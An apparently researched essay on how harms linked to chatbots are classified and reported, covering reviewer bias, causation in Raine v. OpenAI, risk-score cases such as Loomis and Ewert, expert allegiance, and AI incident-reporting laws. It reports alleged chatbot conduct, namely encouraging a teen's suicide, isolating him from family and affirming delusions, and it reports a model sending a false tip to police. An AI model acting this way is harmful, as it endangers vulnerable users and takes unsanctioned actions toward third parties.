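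### Knowing how the story ended

An incident reviewer nearly always knows that the user came to harm, and this can distort her judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if the person who made it could not have foreseen the result.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each result had been. Students who didn't know the result gave the British about a one-in-three chance of victory, while those he told that the British had won put it at more than half.

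The study of outcome bias closest to incident review is *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* by Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991). They took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care, without telling them the purpose of the study. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

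Those doctors used their own idea of reasonable care, without a checklist, so a guide with defined items might reduce the effect. A formula would not necessarily remove it, because people still have to code the items. A reviewer who knows that a user killed himself may read "I understand why you feel that way" as encouragement, and the formula will then add the points for encouragement.

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to be enough. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They asked others whether a city that hadn't paid, and then flooded, had been negligent. About a quarter of the first group thought the precaution was worthwhile, but more than half of the second group found the city negligent. An instruction about hindsight made no significant difference.

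Hiding the outcome works better for judging whether a chatbot's replies were reasonable, because a reviewer needs only the conversation up to each reply. She needs to know the outcome to judge severity and cause, so she should rate the replies first, lock that rating, and only then read what happened.

Even a reviewer who doesn't know the details may guess that every transcript she is given ended badly. A company can prevent this by mixing in conversations from users who came to no harm. This would also show how often unharmed users receive the same kind of reply. If the chatbot also affirmed strange beliefs for half of the unharmed users, affirmation alone would be weak evidence that the chatbot caused a breakdown.

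The company could measure its own outcome bias by copying Caplan's design. One group of reviewers would rate the replies in 40 old transcripts, some with a mild ending attached and others with a grave one. A second group would rate the same replies with the endings swapped. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would be due to the endings, apart from chance and ordinary disagreement.

### What each side in Raine v. OpenAI counts as a cause

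People can agree on most of the facts and still disagree about cause because they compare what happened with different alternatives. One example is a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, he began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025.

His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him. They attribute his death to what the chatbot did over months of conversation.

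OpenAI replied in November that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company's two main grounds were that Adam had told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context.

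Much of both accounts could be true. OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts suggests that Adam would have been in danger even if he had never used ChatGPT. His parents' complaint raises the question of what would have happened if ChatGPT had behaved differently. Someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts might be at risk without ChatGPT and still have survived if they had used a version that behaved differently.

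Under California's standard jury instructions, a "substantial factor" in causing harm must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct generally doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. On that test, Adam's earlier risk factors would clear OpenAI only if they would have led to his death without the chatbot's conduct.

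The 100 referrals are also good evidence that the chatbot did not simply withhold help, but the total can't show whether they protected him. That depends on what the chatbot wrote before and after them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, in another suit against OpenAI, a father counted the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions of his son's chats. Two reviewers could agree on either number and still disagree about how the conversations affected the user.

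The Raine case is now part of a much larger proceeding. On 3 February, the Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) coordinated it with similar suits. There were twelve at that point, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 on 1 December, when the sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in such suits are applying familiar legal doctrines, including negligence and wrongful death, to a new kind of harm.

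On the Naranjo scale, the dispute would mostly be over the fifth question, whether other causes alone could have produced the harm. OpenAI would presumably answer yes, which scores −1, and the family no, which scores +2. That three-point difference can move a case from "possible" to "probable", and Naranjo's raters disagreed more on this question than on any other.

An incident reviewer can't settle such a dispute with a better scale, but she can say which comparison she is making. For the man in the invented case, she might write:

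> This chatbot probably made his illness worse than it would have been with a chatbot that questioned his belief. I can't tell whether he would have fallen ill without any chatbot, because the surviving transcript does not show when the belief began. If the logs show he was already sleepless and grandiose before the long sessions started, I would still think the chatbot made his illness worse, but not that it started it.

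## Who answers for a classification

When the reviewer of the invented case writes that the chatbot probably made the man's illness worse, his partner may think the finding is too lenient on the company, and the company may think it is too harsh. Whether either can show that the reviewer made a mistake depends on the record her method produced.

An outsider who has a score's item ratings and weights can recalculate the total. With SPJ, the outsider can read and dispute the reviewer's reasons, but a second expert who follows the same guide may in good faith choose a different category. A score can still be hard to check, because its weights may be secret or nobody may have tested whether they suit the person in the file. Courts in Wisconsin and Canada have each had to deal with one of these problems.

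### A score with secret weights

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool that untrained volunteers matched in Dressel and Farid's study. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the tool when he refused probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

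Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treats its weights as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not see the calculation and so could not challenge its accuracy.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

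- the weights are secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk people;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool overrates the risk of minority offenders;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court reasoned that Loomis could at least check the facts that went into the score. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times. If he had been arrested only twice, he could have pointed out the error, but he could not have worked out whether correcting it would lower his risk from high to medium. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

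The warnings probably help less than the court hoped. A judge who learns that the weights are secret still doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet, since a judge can nearly always find some in a criminal record. Loomis's judge said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody can test that. Outsiders would have much the same difficulty checking an AI company's classifications if the company used a secret score and had a reviewer confirm each result.

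### A published tool that nobody had checked

Jeffrey Ewert, who is serving two life sentences in Canada for murder and attempted murder, objected to five tools that the prison service used, including the original VRAG and the Static-99. Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and he complained that the tools' developers had tested them mainly on people who were not Indigenous. Publishing the weights would not have helped him, because anyone can look up how the VRAG and the Static-99 award points.

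A Canadian statute requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about an offender is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held 7–2 that this duty covers risk scores and that the service had breached it. The service had known since 2000 that the tools producing the scores might not work properly for Indigenous prisoners. It could have done research to find out, but it did none and kept using them. The two dissenting judges thought the statute required only accurate records of the scores, not evidence that the tools worked. All nine judges rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

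The court did not find that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. Stephen Hart, the HCR-20 developer, testified for Ewert that some cultural bias was likely, but he couldn't tell whether it was trivial or intolerable. Marnie Rice, who helped develop the VRAG, testified for the government that the tools were valid. The trial judge preferred Hart's evidence. The two witnesses had spent much of their careers on opposite sides of the dispute between judgment and formulas, which makes their disagreement less surprising.

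The ruling matters most for its effect on who has to prove what. The Federal Court of Appeal had expected Ewert to show that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous people. A prisoner can't show this, because it requires the records of hundreds of other prisoners, which only the prison service has. The Supreme Court instead asked whether the service had taken reasonable steps to check. Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada* reports that the service told Ewert in 2005 that it would review its tools, and that two courts relied on this promise when they dismissed an earlier case of his, but that the service never completed the research.

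Chatbot users are in Ewert's position. If a company builds a score from reports by English-speaking Americans and applies it to a user in Brazil, the company can check whether the score works for Brazilians, but the user can't. An SPJ guide may also work for some users and not others, since "withdrew from people who might have disagreed" could mean different things for someone who lives alone and someone in a three-generation household. A reviewer may notice this and adjust her rating, but outsiders would need follow-up data to know whether such adjustments help.

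### Experts who know who is paying

A reasoned judgment is also hard for an outsider to question because a capable expert can write a persuasive explanation for more than one conclusion. If experts lean towards whoever hired them, their written reasons may not show it.

Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2013. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk tools if they would return later to score case files for pay. Of the 118 who signed up, 108 came back. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, and a lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, claiming to work for the prosecution with one group and for the defence with the other. Both groups then scored the same sexual offenders. The researchers discarded the results of four participants who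 guessed that it was an experiment.

The Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R) leaves more to the assessor's judgment than the Static-99R. Assessors using the PCL-R must decide, for example, whether a person is superficially charming, while the Static-99R is mostly a count of facts such as earlier convictions. On the three main cases, the experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average, on a scale with a maximum of 40.

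The table's first row comes from *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024). The second row is the first converted with the formula used earlier for AUCs, and it would be 50% if there were no bias.

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sides (d) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that a prosecution expert gives the higher score | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |
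| Pairs in which the prosecution expert's score is higher by more than two standard errors | 29% | 18% to 20% |

Two standard errors on the PCL-R is about six points. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs.

The shift in scores was smaller on the Static-99R, the more factual tool, than on the PCL-R. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that the Static-99R shift was statistically significant in only one of four cases. This is good evidence for factual items, but it does not isolate the effect of adding them up, because assessors also add up the PCL-R's items and its scores still shifted.

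Scores also varied widely within each side. In one case, the prosecution group's PCL-R scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and the defence group's from about 17 to 34. Nobody could have told from a single score of 28 whether the expert had leaned towards the client. The researchers could detect the bias only because they compared many experts on the same file.

The difference may be larger in real cases. Short describes an earlier study of 23 trials in Texas that found a larger difference in PCL-R scores (d = 1.03). Lawyers in those trials could choose their experts and spent much longer with them. Some experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take capital cases from the defence but not from the prosecution,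 and none would do the reverse. Those eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 who would work for any party.

Two experts who agree on a total score can still present it differently. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 evaluators for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* and found that those who usually worked for the defence favoured ways of reporting the score that made the risk look as low as possible. One way is to choose a comparison group with a low reoffending rate. An AI company makes a similar choice when it reports harmful replies as a share of either all messages or only those from users in distress.

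Giving experts more structure doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed a child's statement about sexual abuse. The researchers told each of them that they were working for the defence, the court or a lawyer for the alleged victim. Half also had to fill in a matrix showing how well each piece of evidence fitted each possible explanation. The three groups gave similar credibility ratings, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. The matrix made no significant difference. An SPJ formulation could be slanted in the same way even if the summary rating was fair, and a company's managers or lawyers might read only the formulation.

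### A company as judge of its own product

Murrie's experts changed their scores after 15 minutes with a lawyer they had just met. An incident reviewer at an AI company may work there for years, own shares in it and eat lunch with the people who trained the model. Nobody has repeated the experiment with incident reviewers, so the size of any bias is unknown, but some bias seems likely.

The bias can also favour a higher rating. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* suggests that assessors may override a score upward to protect themselves from blame if the person offends again. A company's reviewer has the same reason to exaggerate the chance of further harm, because an unnecessary telephone call has little consequence for her. But she has an incentive to understate the severity of past harm and the chatbot's contribution to it. Hoefer points out that a candid incident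 report, which may record what failed and what engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

The best-known decision of this kind concerns harm to other people rather than to the user. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described gun violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI then contacted the police, and later that month told the Canadian government that it had changed its referral criteria and would have reported the account under the new ones.

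In an April post, OpenAI published the flexible criteria described earlier, which a user can meet without mentioning a target, means and timing. The post doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge, and it leaves out the older criteria, so readers can't compare the two versions.

The attack alone does not prove that the decision in June was unreasonable. To judge it fairly, an outsider would need to know what the staff had read and how many similar accounts they had declined to report. Suppose there were 500 such accounts and one of the users later carried out an attack. Reporting them all would have sent the police to 499 people who attacked nobody, and some people would still think that worthwhile. But almost nobody outside OpenAI could debate this before the attack, because the public didn't know what the threshold was or that the company had applied it to this user.

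A published formula would have let people object to the threshold in advance, but if it had required a target, means and timing, the reviewers could have applied it correctly and still not called the police. Written reasons from a structured professional judgment might have shown why the staff hesitated, but only to someone with the right to read them.

The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes requiring chatbot companies to maintain, disclose and follow a policy on violent threats, and holding them legally accountable for carrying it out in good faith. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats to the police. Requiring threats to be specific could bring back the problem that OpenAI's newer criteria are meant to avoid, since a threat may not seem specific if the user never names a target.

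### Accountability for process and for outcome

Under the NYU proposal, a company would be judged by how it made its decision, whereas critics of OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mostly judged the company by what happened next. Psychologists call the first approach process accountability and the second outcome accountability, and the two affect people's judgment differently.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on people who expect to justify their judgments to others. People think more carefully and self-critically if they expect to explain how they decided. If they expect others to judge them only by results, they are more likely to defend an earlier choice, for example by putting more money into a failing project. Accountability helps most when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when they face a well-informed audience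 whose view they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and those who have already committed themselves look for justifications.

An incident reviewer who answers only to her manager knows what he would like to hear. It would be better to tell her, before she opens a file, that an outside panel might ask her to explain any of her ratings. The panel should choose files at random, because if it asked only about cases that ended in disaster, she would in effect be accountable for outcomes and would have good reason to rate everything as high-risk.

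Later experiments qualify the case for process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which it beat outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each clue adds something by itself, but not on complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. This is awkward for SPJ, because its supporters value it for handling clues that depend on each other. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023) found no benefit from having to justify one's process.

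Professionals may respond better to accountability. In *Accountability and the quality of regulatory judgment processes* (2022), it improved professional regulators' recall of information and kept them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. Both effects would help someone reviewing a nine-month transcript. The experiment is closer to incident review than most, but the research as a whole gives only moderate reason to expect that ratings will be more accurate if reviewers have to explain them. Even if accuracy doesn't improve, a written explanation gives a user's family something to contest.

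A company can judge a reviewer by outcomes only when she makes a forecast. If she rated 200 users as low-risk, the company can check how many of them came to further harm, and it should judge her on all 200 rather than on a single case that made the news. For ratings of severity and causal contribution, she can answer only for how she reached them.

### Who decides whether to report

Laws on AI incidents mostly leave the first classification to the company.

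| Law | What the company must report | What the company decides first |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (not yet in force) | Serious incidents | Whether the harm was serious and whether the system probably caused it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Whether the event qualifies and whether anyone is in imminent danger |
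| California, SB 243 | Yearly count of referrals to crisis services, from July 2027 | Which messages express suicidal thoughts |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Whether the event qualifies |

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes hospitalisation, so it could cover the man in the invented case. SB 53 almost certainly would not, because it mainly addresses catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. New York's law also focuses on critical harms from the most advanced models. SB 243 is much closer to the subject because it applies to companion chatbots, but companies report what the chatbot did rather than what happened to the user, so a company whose chatbot missed every suicidal user would report zero.

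None of these laws requires a particular scoring method, so a company may classify an incident by formula, by SPJ or by unstructured opinion. Regulators can question the result only if they hear of the incident. California has tried to rely less on companies for this by also accepting reports of critical safety incidents from the public. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. It recommends making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest. It also points out that no standards exist for AI incident reports, so two honest companies might report very different numbers.

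If a deadline runs from the day the company discovers or confirms an incident, a company that investigates slowly gains time. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, which was fairly prompt, but the police complained about the roughly two months before the company detected it.

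### Moving a case across a threshold

A company that wants to report fewer cases can do so under either method. Suppose a law required companies to report every case that scored at least 9 on the 12-point scale used earlier. The first reviewer gave the man 10. If she switched to the second reviewer's answers, which were just as defensible, his total would be 8 and the company would not have to report his case. Under SPJ, she would only need to write "moderate" instead of "high" and add a sentence about his supportive partner.

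How a method treats missing facts also matters. The 12-point scale gives one point for anything unknown, so a company could lower some totals by investigating. If unknown facts scored 0, the company could keep totals low by not investigating, for example by never asking relatives about lost sleep. An SPJ guide that lets reviewers omit a rating has a similar weakness, so outsiders should ask how often reviewers omitted one.

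Outsiders can check a company's published scores for signs that it lowered some to avoid reporting cases. Suppose the duty to report begins at 9, and a company's totals for a year show 70 cases at 7, 110 at 8, 15 at 9 and 50 at 10. The reporting threshold is the only obvious reason for 9 to be so much rarer than 8 or 10. This test doesn't work with SPJ, because three categories are too few to show such a gap. It also fails if the company changes the weights or the cut-off without announcing it, so outsiders would need every version of the formula and the date each took effect.

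Under either method, a regulator could have an independent panel reclassify old cases without knowing what the company decided. Suppose the company reported 100 cases last year and left 900 unreported. The panel rereads all 100 reported cases and would have left out 15 of them. It also rereads a random 100 of the unreported cases and would have reported 15. At that rate, it would have reported about 135 of the 900, with a margin of error of roughly 60 either way.

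100 − 15 + 135 = 220

The panel would therefore have reported about 220 cases where the company reported 100. Some of the differences are bound to be ordinary disagreement, but if the two were equally strict, about as many cases would move out of the reported group as into it. Here the panel moved 15 out and 135 in, so the company was more lenient than the panel. That doesn't prove that the company cheated or that the panel was right. The regulator would also have to pay the panel, because experts hired by the company or by users' lawyers might lean towards their clients, as the experts in Murrie's study did.
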